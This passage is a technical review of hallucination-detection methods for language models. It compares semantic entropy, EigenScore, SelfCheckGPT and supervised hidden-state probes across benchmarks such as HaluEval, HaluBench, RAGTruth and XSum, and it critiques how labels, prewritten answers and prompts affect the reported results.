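In selective prediction, a system answers only if the risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Phillips and colleagues used about 150 calibration questions to choose each threshold so that the error rate among answered questions would meet a target. They then measured how far the error rate on the test questions missed that target, averaged over targets from 5 to 30 per cent.

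Semantic entropy can fail at strict error-rate targets because many questions share its lowest value. Suppose all samples agree for 40 of 100 questions, and six of those 40 answers are wrong. The system can either answer all 40, with an error rate of 15 per cent, or answer none. It can't reach a 5 per cent target by answering only some of them, because all 40 have the same score. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a large share of the questions had a semantic entropy of zero, including many that the model answered wrongly. The correctness probe gave these questions different scores, and often assigned higher risk to the wrong answers.

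On TriviaQA with Gemma-3-4B, semantic entropy and the probe both have an AUROC of 0.752, but semantic entropy misses the target error rate by 21.5 percentage points on average and the probe by 7.4. The 21.5-point figure has a bootstrap standard deviation of about 15 points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. On the same dataset, semantic entropy is closer to the target than the probe by 3.2 points with Llama-3.2-3B and by 1.8 points with Qwen3-4B, even though the probe has the higher AUROC with Qwen.

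Ministral-8B on BioASQ, the example Phillips and colleagues use to show the danger of relying on entropy, is also less one-sided when averaged over the targets. Semantic entropy misses the targets by 7.1 points on average, the probe by 7.3 and their combination by 6.1. The average negative log-probability of the answer is the clear failure among the entropy-based scores, missing by 18.7 points.

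## Controlled experiments on benchmark construction, labels and prompts

The best detector varies by benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Three studies each examine one condition: whether someone wrote the answers in advance, which rule is used to judge them, and whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Prewritten answers and a text-only control

Many hallucination datasets provide prewritten answers instead of having the tested model generate them. For *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and a filter then kept the ones that were hard to recognise as false. True and false answers produced this way may differ in wording, length or style, and a probe could learn those differences without learning anything about the tested model's own errors.

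In the preprint *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much of the published accuracy comes from such cues. They ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few of the detectors on 11 more models. They class HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced. They describe the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as live-generated, which should mean a model answered the questions freely.

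The detectors include a new supervised probe, DRIFT, based on how hidden states change between layers. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each of four layers, located at 60, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of the model's depth. For every pair of layers, it computes the difference between the two averages, the length of that difference and the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Each hidden state has 8,192 coordinates, so the six pairs give 49,164 numbers, which are the inputs to a logistic regression. A variant, DRIFT-concat, uses the averaged hidden states themselves. The study's version of SAPLMA is also a logistic regression, on the last token's hidden state at one layer.

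The text-only control does not use hidden states. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated and reference answers. It has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with a similar AUROC on that benchmark may be responding only to the text.

The control is hard to interpret, because the printed formula can't produce that result. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the false one is "Lyon", the formula gives both items the similarity between "Paris" and "Lyon". In a dataset made of such pairs, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The control may instead have compared each answer with the reference. A correct answer identical to the reference would then score 1, and almost every false answer would score less. But this comparison uses the reference, which no detector has. A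 fairer control would train a classifier on the words of some answers, without their references, and test it on others.

A second run on HaluEval is better evidence. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 with prewritten answers but only 0.62 when the model answered the questions itself. Real errors may be harder to detect than errors that ChatGPT invented on request, but even then, results on prewritten answers would be misleading. In the pilot test by Lee and colleagues, a direction learned from prewritten TruthfulQA answers also failed on generated ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that teacher forcing inflates results by up to 43 points, though their only before-and-after comparison on the same dataset shows a difference of 34.

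Wording cues also don't explain every HaluEval result. SAPLMA reached only 0.54 on HaluEval, although it is a logistic probe on the same model's hidden states. DRIFT averages over all the answer's tokens, and this average may retain more information about wording than the last token does. However, DRIFT-concat and SAPLMA tie on HaluBench, so this difference does not always matter.

### Probes and other detectors on HaluBench

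The main results for Llama-3.3-70B include results on TruthfulQA, which supplies a right and a wrong answer to each of 817 questions, and on 500 items from HaluBench. HalluShift is a training-free score equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two layers. The variance probe is a logistic regression on how much each coordinate of the hidden states varies across ten sampled answers.

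| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Variance probe | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The two supervised probes do about as well on HaluBench across all 12 models, which range from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The averages are:

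| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.878 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.539 | 0.583 |

The paper reports an average of 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT on HaluBench, but the 12 individual results average 0.583. DRIFT-concat matches or beats DRIFT on both datasets, so taking differences between layers does not seem to help.

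Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes detect hallucinations in freely generated answers and that most established label-free methods perform near chance. HaluBench cannot support the claim about probes, because most of its answers were not freely generated. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) built it from six sources, as they describe in *Lynx*. For four of these, they kept the dataset's correct answer to some questions and had GPT-4o introduce a small error into the answer to others. The fifth, HaluEval, contributes 10,000 of the roughly 15,000 items. The sixth, RAGTruth, contributes 900 items, whose answers came from other language models.

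If the 500 test items are a random sample of HaluBench, about two thirds of them come from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that they do not base any conclusions on their HaluEval results, but their main positive result probably depends heavily on the same dataset.

The control's results are also inconsistent. Its AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main table, and the verification table implies the same value, but a figure shows about 0.50 on live-generated data. The main table has no control result for RAGTruth, so 0.77 is the only value available. The control scores lower on TruthfulQA (0.69) and MedHallu (0.71), which the paper treats as contaminated, so by the paper's own measure HaluBench should count as contaminated too.

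DRIFT and SAPLMA still beat the control by about 14 points on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, the control scores 0.69 for all 12 models because it uses only the answers, which are the same for every model. DRIFT's average there, however, is below the control's score, and SAPLMA's is less than two points above it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat any result within 0.05 of the control as a possible artifact. SAPLMA exceeds the control by more than that margin on TruthfulQA with only two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

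The paper does not apply the rule consistently. On HaluEval, it flags DRIFT-concat's 0.95 but not DRIFT's 0.96, which it lists as the best artifact-free result. DRIFT's results also differ between tables. On MedHallu, it scores 0.55 in the main table and 0.890 in the verification table. On HaluBench, it scores 0.915 in one table and 0.804 in the table of transfer tests. These gaps are too large to be rounding errors, and the paper does not explain them.

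The claim that label-free methods perform near chance is also too strong. The text gives a range of 0.49 to 0.62 for five baselines on HaluBench, but three of them score 0.67 in the table. Even with only 100 held-out items, a random detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so 0.67 is nearly three standard deviations above chance. HalluShift's 0.31 is about as far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.69. These detectors are weak, and all score below the text-only control, but their scores carry some information about the labels.

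INSIDE's result of 0.50 is weak evidence of how well EigenScore works, because EigenScore gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. TruthfulQA pairs every question with both a right and a wrong answer. In four of HaluBench's sources, Ravi and colleagues picked at random which questions would get an altered answer, so the model's uncertainty about a question is unrelated to the label. EigenScore could work perfectly on the model's own answers and still score about 0.50 on such items. The same is true of semantic entropy, though the study tested only probes trained to predict it, not the full method.

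That explanation doesn't apply to SelfCheckGPT, which scores the given answer. Its 0.54 is surprisingly low, considering how well its entailment version did on TriviaQA in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The sampling may be the cause. According to the paper's reproducibility notes, all generation used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Ten greedy answers to one question would normally be identical, leaving INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT with no disagreement to measure. The notes may be wrong, though, since the variance probe reached 0.82 on HaluBench and would have had nothing to learn from identical samples.

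The variance probe's score of 0.27 on TruthfulQA may be a result of pairing right and wrong answers to the same question. The samples depend only on the question, so both answers have the same variance. If one answer is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises the first label will get the second one wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead attribute the score to myths that the model repeats with confidence, which would make low variance a sign of error. This explanation is less likely, because a probe trained on labelled answers from the same dataset should learn that relationship and score above 0.5.

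The paper still shows that supervised probes can separate true from false prewritten answers on HaluBench with many different models, usually better than the word-based control does. This does not show whether they detect the model's own errors, and the paper's best evidence on that question is DRIFT's 0.62 on HaluEval. The near-chance results for INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT are not a fair test of geometric scores or sampling.

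### Replacing ROUGE labels

When a study lets the model write its own answers, it must then judge whether they are correct. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, judged the same answers with two methods to see how the choice of method affects detector results. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA without any supporting passage. The first method accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. The second used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and counted refusals as hallucinations. The table gives averages over the three datasets for prompts without example answers.

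| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Hidden Score | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Switching from ROUGE labels to GPT-4o-mini labels reverses the order of EigenScore and semantic entropy. EigenScore leads by 1.2 and 3.5 points with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy leads by 7.4 and 5.6 points with GPT-4o-mini labels. The same reversal occurs with both models when the prompt includes five example answers.

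Length probably explains much of this. ROUGE-L labels many long but correct answers as hallucinations. EigenScore tends to rise with length (the correlation is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it appears to detect these supposed errors. For Mistral, answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.908 under ROUGE, higher than every detector in the table. Chen and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to judge answers in some of their tests, so part of EigenScore's lead there may reflect length.

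Human annotators agreed far more with GPT-4o-mini than with ROUGE on a sample of 200 answers (agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.14). Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked cases where the two conflicted, so the gap on ordinary answers should be smaller. Their headline losses also look larger than they are, because they divided the difference by the lower score. They report a 45.9 per cent drop for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, but the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 is 31 per cent of the original score.

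Length remains a useful baseline even with the better labels. When the prompt includes examples, the average length of the ten samples reaches 0.721 with Llama and 0.713 with Mistral. EigenScore reaches 0.746 and 0.694, and semantic entropy 0.773 and 0.732. A detector that requires more computation than counting tokens should at least beat this baseline, and of the two, only semantic entropy beats it with both models. Janiak and colleagues also found that HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer, so probes trained on that dataset could benefit from length too.

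The study independently tests the Hidden Score on short answers, which the benchmark by Li and colleagues left out. The score's best average AUROCs under GPT-4o-mini labels are 0.648 for Llama and 0.641 for Mistral, both with examples in the prompt. Even these may be inflated, because none of the AUROCs in the study is below 0.5, which suggests that the direction of each score was chosen after seeing the labels. The study did not include supervised probes.

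### Reasoning before the answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt instead of the labels. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before answering. This often makes answers more accurate, but it can make the remaining errors look more certain. Once the model has written an argument for a wrong conclusion, the wrong answer follows naturally from the text and may get a high probability.

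The effect is clear on multiple-choice questions because the correct answers are not in doubt. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5 to 97.7 per cent, while the AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.860 to 0.774. The AUROC also fell on the other two multiple-choice datasets, by 5.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.9 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

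The main experiment compared a direct prompt with three reasoning prompts. The first asked the model to think step by step, the second to break the question into subproblems, and the third to do as much as possible in each reasoning step. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They summarized news articles and answered questions from HaluEval, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things. Cheng and colleagues labelled the outputs once by matching text and once by semantic similarity.

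AUROC fell in 440 of a stated 768 experiments. But self-reported certainty has no results for the DeepSeek model or for summaries, which leaves 726 cases, so the share that declined is 61 per cent. The last two columns of the table below compare the direct prompt with the step-by-step prompt, averaged over the three question-answering datasets, all available models and both kinds of label. Sharpness measures how concentrated the model's internal activations are on particular words of the context. One version of SelfCheckGPT asks a language model whether the samples support the answer, and the other uses an entailment model.

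| Detector | Cases in which AUROC fell | Direct prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported certainty | 42 of 54 | 0.645 | 0.602 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 68 of 96 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
| Sharpness | 68 of 96 | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| Perplexity | 64 of 96 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 56 of 96 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Hidden Score | 53 of 96 | 0.598 | 0.602 |
| EigenScore | 48 of 96 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
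| Attention Score | 41 of 96 | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Methods that ask a model for its judgement lose the most, about four points on average. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film, and reasoning raised its stated certainty from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling could still reveal the uncertainty, because a few samples contained the correct answer, *The Kentuckian*.

The averages don't cleanly support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that consistency methods withstand reasoning better than methods based on internal states. Among the methods they class as consistency methods, EigenScore is unchanged, but the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT loses 2.4 points. The Hidden and Attention Scores, which are based on internal states, rise slightly, though they were weak to begin with and so had less to lose.

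They also report that advanced detectors lose their usual advantage over perplexity when the model reasons. These averages don't show that advantage even with the direct prompt, where perplexity had the highest AUROC.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, reasoning changes which questions the model gets wrong. If it mainly corrects the errors that are easy to detect, AUROC can fall even though the detector works as well as before on each remaining error. Comparing questions the model gets wrong under both prompts with those it gets right under both would show whether the detector itself got worse. Second, the reported AUROCs never drop below 0.5, so a score whose direction reversed under the new prompt would still appear to work.

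The choice of labels often matters more than the prompt. For Mistral's direct answers on TriviaQA, the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT has an AUROC of 0.845 with text-matching labels and 0.586 with semantic labels. Cheng and colleagues left out supervised probes, expecting them to generalise poorly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on reasoned answers would avoid the losses.

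## Results on summarization, retrieved documents and long answers

Most of the tests so far used questions with one short correct answer. A summary or a page-long reply has no single correct form and can be mostly right but still contain an error. Both properties create problems for detectors that work on short answers.

### How longer outputs differ from short answers

Suppose a news article says that a bridge closed in May and that the repairs cost £2 million, along with several other details. One faithful summary might give the date and another the cost. Neither summary implies the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups. Five faithful summaries that each picked a different detail would score log 5, the maximum for five samples, as if the model were guessing. EigenScore has the same weakness, because sentences about different details will usually have different embeddings.

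The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT should cope better, because it measures contradiction instead of difference. In the implementation by Li and colleagues, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts a given sentence of the answer. The detector averages these probabilities over the samples and uses the highest sentence average as the risk score. The date and the cost of the repairs don't contradict each other, so neither summary would look risky. A summary that put the closure in June would look risky, provided some of the samples mention May.

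Longer outputs contain more claims, but most studies give the whole output one label. If each claim has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 14 per cent for five claims and 46 per cent for twenty. Length therefore predicts the label without showing which claim is wrong. A detector that uses the highest sentence score as the answer's score benefits from this automatically, because an answer with more sentences has more chances of a high score.

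Detectors that average over tokens can miss a local error. For example, if four wrong tokens in a 200-token answer each have a negative log-probability of 2 and the rest each have 0.2, the wrong tokens raise the average from 0.2 to 0.236 and the perplexity from 1.22 to 1.27. Differences in topic or style between two answers could easily have a larger effect. A probe that averages hidden states has a similar problem, since the four tokens make up only 2 per cent of the average. The problem may be smaller for probes in practice, because later tokens attend to earlier ones and their hidden states can contain information about an earlier error.

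### One-sentence summaries

XSum pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence reference summaries. Older summarization systems made many errors on it. *HALT-RAG* (2025) cites a 2020 finding by Joshua Maynez and colleagues that over 70 per cent of single-sentence XSum summaries contained hallucinations.

In the 17-dataset benchmark by Li and colleagues, every tested model wrote its own XSum summaries, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. The table includes PRISM, a supervised probe that uses hidden states from a prompt about whether the text is true.

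| Detector on XSum | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.533 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.501 | 0.521 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.561 | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.520 | 0.531 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.559 | 0.519 | 0.563 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.613 | 0.615 | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.586 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.700 | 0.644 | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.631 |
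| Perplexity | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Logistic probe | 0.562 | 0.648 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.597 |
| SAPLMA | 0.566 | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| MIND | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.637 |
| PRISM | 0.624 | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0.665 | 0.655 |

On summarization, EigenScore and semantic entropy do no better than guessing. The benchmark uses the test labels to set whether each method's high or low scores indicate hallucination, so a random detector would average an AUROC of about 0.53 on 200 summaries, half of them hallucinated. EigenScore averages slightly less than that, and semantic entropy about the same.

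The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.631 using the same five samples, so the samples did contain information about errors. It beat lexical similarity and the BERTScore version with all four models. Those two methods measure how similar the samples are, so this result fits the idea that contradictions between summaries are more informative than differences.

SAPLMA and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT have almost the same average, but they do well on different models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the SelfCheckGPT version is the best detector in the benchmark at 0.700, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.627 to 0.768. SAPLMA's interval is 0.484 to 0.650. With the other three models, SAPLMA leads by 2 to 6 points. The 0.700 may be somewhat too high, because picking the best of many detectors on 200 summaries favours detectors that did well by chance.

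SAPLMA's AUROC is 9 to 19 points lower on XSum than its average on question answering with the same model. The small training set of about 600 XSum summaries is unlikely to be the main cause, because TruthfulQA supplied even fewer training answers and SAPLMA still reached an AUROC of at least 0.751 there with every model.

The labels may account for some of the difficulty. Under its instructions, GPT-4o-mini should mark an answer correct if it agrees with a reference, and as a hallucination if it matches a known wrong answer or introduces fabricated facts. Neither rule covers a faithful summary that picks a different detail than the reference does. The three worked examples in the instructions all concern short factual questions, so they don't show how to label such a summary.

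XSum's references add to the problem because each one is the article's original opening sentence, which the dataset removes from the text the model sees. The reference can therefore contain a fact missing from the remaining text. A model that guessed this fact from memory would match the reference and count as correct, although its summary would be unfaithful to the text. No detector can rank such cases reliably if their labels are inconsistent.

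### Summaries with inserted errors

A dataset can avoid inconsistent references by starting with a correct summary and adding an error. HaluEval includes such summaries, also written by ChatGPT. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested five detectors that use only the text. Three measure how similar the output is to the source, using word overlap (ROUGE-L), token embeddings (BERTScore) or sentence embeddings. The fourth uses an entailment model to estimate whether the source supports the output, and the fifth combines this estimate with sentence similarity.

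Faujdar and Kadvani set the thresholds and the combined detector's weights on 1,000 examples per task and tested on 2,000 others. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.873 on question answering and 0.749 on dialogue, but only 0.574 on summaries. The other four detectors scored even lower on summaries, with BERTScore the lowest at 0.469. They attribute the drop to small factual edits in long summaries that are otherwise faithful, because the unchanged text dominates any measure of overlap. The entailment model also received only the first 800 characters of each source, so it couldn't check claims about the rest.

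This failure is harder to see in BERTScore's F1 score, which is 0.658 on the summaries. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags). On an evenly split test set, flagging every summary gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. BERTScore flagged nearly every summary, with a recall of 0.991.

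The experiment included no hidden-state detectors, so it can't show whether a probe would find the inserted errors. It suggests that HaluEval's summaries would test probes more fairly than its question-answering items, because simple text comparisons predict the summaries' labels much less accurately. A classifier trained on the wording of the summaries might still find cues that these five methods missed.

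### Answers based on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. RAGTruth collects outputs of this kind from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. Human annotators marked every passage that conflicted with the source, was unsupported by it, or was subjective or impossible to verify.

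The two studies that ran supervised probes on RAGTruth disagree about whether they work. Li and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.703 to 0.780 for SAPLMA, depending on the model, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B. These are the results from the first study:

| Detector on RAGTruth | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.548 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.551 |
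| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.513 | 0.612 | 0.579 | 0.577 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.674 |
| Perplexity | 0.621 | 0.708 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.689 |
| SAPLMA | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.734 | 0.764 | 0.745 |
| MIND | 0.629 | 0.652 | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
| PRISM | 0.620 | 0.802 | 0.603 | 0.690 | 0.679 |

EigenScore and semantic entropy score below the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, as they do on XSum. Perplexity comes within 3 to 8 points of SAPLMA on every model.

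The studies used different answers. Li and colleagues had the models under test write new answers to RAGTruth's prompts and had GPT-4o-mini label them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that their 500 answers came from a retrieval system in normal use and that human experts labelled them. That description matches the original RAGTruth outputs. Llama-3.3-70B is not one of the six models that wrote those outputs, so it most likely only processed other models' answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report a RAGTruth result for a probe that they say cannot be used without prewritten answers, which also suggests this.

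Perplexity helps narrow down the cause of the disagreement. It shows a similar gap, even though it has no parameters to train and so can't be affected by a lack of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's log-probability baseline, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, reaches only 0.52. Sriramanan and colleagues' RAGTruth results with Llama-2-7B provide a third combination of answers and labels.

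| Study | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | the tested model | GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 to 0.738 |
| Sriramanan and colleagues | the tested model | human annotators | 0.537 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | probably other models | human annotators | 0.52 |

With human labels, perplexity detects hallucinations at close to chance, whether or not the tested model wrote the answers. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the source of the text. But Llama-2-7B is also an older model, and Sriramanan and colleagues used only summaries, so these differences could contribute too.

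GPT-4o-mini's labels could make detection easier in at least two ways. First, human annotators mark an answer as hallucinated for a single unsupported phrase. A judge that compares the whole answer with a reference may overlook such a phrase and flag mainly the larger errors, which are probably easier to detect. Second, RAGTruth mixes news summaries with other tasks. If the judge marks hallucinations more often on one task than on another, any detector that can tell the tasks apart will score above 0.5, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a task. Li and colleagues don't say what they used as reference answers for RAGTruth, so the size of either effect is hard to estimate.

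The near-chance results in the second study also need caution, because the paper's text and table disagree. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table gives 0.78 for the variance probe, which uses ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for PRISM. With about 100 held-out answers in RAGTruth's class proportions, a random detector's result would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. PRISM's 0.39 could be due to chance, but the variance probe's 0.78 is more than four standard deviations above 0.5.

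If the 0.78 is correct, a probe that uses sampling detects hallucinations on RAGTruth better than any other method in the study, and the paper is wrong to claim that every detector fails on RAGTruth. But the figure may be an error. The paper never discusses it, and the table's row of best scores lists 0.57 for RAGTruth. The samples come from Llama-3.3-70B, so they measure that model's uncertainty about a prompt, which may not match the mistakes another model made. The doubts about the paper's sampling settings also apply here.

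The score of 0.57 comes from a probe trained without human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on pairs of an answer and a corrupted copy, which they made by swapping a name, changing a number, reversing a negation or making a similar edit. They call it the only label-free method that exceeds chance on RAGTruth, but report that no method does so significantly. With about 100 answers, 0.57 is well within the range that random scores would produce.

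SAPLMA's score of 0.46 more plausibly comes from the small training set of about 400 answers than from its reliance on one token. DRIFT-concat averages hidden states over the whole answer, much as Li and colleagues' SAPLMA does, and it reaches only 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that results on RAGTruth still varied a good deal between random seeds at that training size. Probes did well on HaluBench with equally few examples, however, so RAGTruth's errors must also be harder to learn from.

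The results from Li and colleagues are closer to how people would use a detector, since each answer was scored using the model that wrote it, and SAPLMA beat perplexity with all four models. They support using a probe to find answers that GPT-4o-mini would reject, but are weaker evidence that a probe can find the individual unsupported statements that human annotators mark. RAGTruth would allow a better test, because it contains human-labelled outputs from Llama-2 and Mistral models whose hidden states anyone can extract. A probe could then be trained and tested on human-labelled answers from the same model that supplies the hidden states.

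### Long free-form answers

There is less evidence on long answers that have no source document. Qin, Zhou and colleagues note in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* that existing approaches either focus on limited domains or rely heavily on external fact-checking tools, which aren't always available.

Sampling methods need an extra step for long answers, because two biographies of the same person will differ throughout even if both are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers these questions several times. Semantic entropy over the short answers gives each claim its own score. If the claim is a birth year, for instance, the samples are all birth years, which are easy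 to compare.

Splitting a long answer into claims and sampling short answers to questions about each claim removes the harmless variation between long answers, but it requires many more samples. An answer with 20 claims, three questions per claim and five samples per question needs 300 short generations. Splitting and questioning can also introduce errors, such as a question that makes sense only in the context of the full answer.

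A probe can avoid this procedure if the hidden states already reflect whether the text is factual. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) report that hidden states do reflect this. Their probe uses a single sample and performs about as well as methods that draw many samples, with a small fraction of the computation. They tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters, several times the size of the largest model in the other comparisons.

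The claim that the probe matches sampling is more modest than the large leads that inventors of other probes report. It is also more credible in one respect than most inventors' comparisons, because Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal, who worked on the probe, helped to develop semantic entropy. They therefore had little reason to run sampling methods carelessly. The result also agrees with the XSum averages, where SAPLMA and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT were almost level.

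Han and colleagues also report that their probes work on text written by other models, using the hidden states of smaller open models that process the text. This makes it less likely that SAPLMA failed on RAGTruth only because Llama-3.3-70B had not written the answers. The type of error, the human labels or the small training set could still explain the failure.

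## Transfer to datasets the detector was not fitted on

Most of the probe results so far come from probes trained and tested on answers from the same dataset. In ordinary use, people ask questions that no labelled dataset covers. A fixed formula should have an advantage on those questions because it has no fitted weights that could overfit a dataset.

A training-free score can still fail on a new dataset. It can rank answers badly because the pattern it measures doesn't correlate with errors there. It can also rank them well but on a different scale, so the old threshold no longer works. If researchers used labels from one dataset to choose the layer, or to decide whether high scores indicate errors, those choices may not suit another dataset. Supervised probes can have all of these problems and can also overfit.

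Pooling answers from several domains can reveal a change in a score's scale that the AUROC on a single new dataset can't. Suppose one right mathematics answer scores 1 and three wrong ones score 2, 3 and 4, while three right history answers score 11, 12 and 13 and one wrong one scores 14. Within each subject, every wrong answer outranks every right one, so both AUROCs are 1. Pooling the eight answers lowers the AUROC to about 0.44, because the wrong mathematics answers all score below the right history answers.

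The eight pooled answers form 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong history answer outranks all four right answers, but each wrong mathematics answer outranks only the right mathematics answer. That makes seven pairs in the correct order and an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing. No single threshold works for both subjects. A cutoff of 1.5 catches every error but also flags every right history answer, and a cutoff of 13.5 misses all the mathematics errors. If half the answers in each subject were wrong, the pooled AUROC would still be only 0.75.

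### Geometric scores on mixed domains

Yeats and colleagues tested for this effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their questions had numerical answers and came from three domains: multiplying whole numbers, dating historical events, and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. They fed the model prewritten responses that quoted the question and gave a number, and they made the wrong answers by changing that number.

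They computed the Hidden Score, the Attention Score and a third measure, matrix entropy. Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues as the Hidden Score, those of the table of dot products between tokens, but divides each by their total to get a share qᵢ:

Matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

For two tokens with unit-length hidden states, it is 0.03 if their similarity is 0.99 and 0.67 if it is 0.2. Unlike the Hidden Score, matrix entropy doesn't change if every hidden state doubles in length. These are the AUROCs for the largest numerical errors:

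| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention Score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The pooled AUROCs are close to what they would be if the scores ranked answers from different domains at random. With three equally large domains and the same share of wrong answers in each, a third of the pairs of a correct and a wrong answer come from the same domain and two thirds from different domains. The Hidden Score's average AUROC within the domains is 0.71. If it ranked the cross-domain pairs at random, its pooled AUROC would be 0.71/3 + 2 × 0.5/3 = 0.57, the value in the table. The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the Attention Score.

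Yeats and colleagues found that the scores varied far more between domains than between right and wrong answers. The prompt probably accounts for some of this, because the Hidden Score includes the prompt's tokens, and a list of words to count is very different text from a multiplication problem.

The best layer also depends on the domain. Every AUROC in the table comes from whichever of the 32 layers did best on the labelled answers. For multiplication that was layer 30 or 31, while for history and counting it was usually layer 14 or 16. Choosing the layer on multiplication questions would therefore give the wrong one for history, even though the formula has no fitted parameters.

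### Which bad answers the scores respond to

Yeats and colleagues also changed the responses in ways other than making the number wrong. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, with all three domains pooled.

| Change to the response | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
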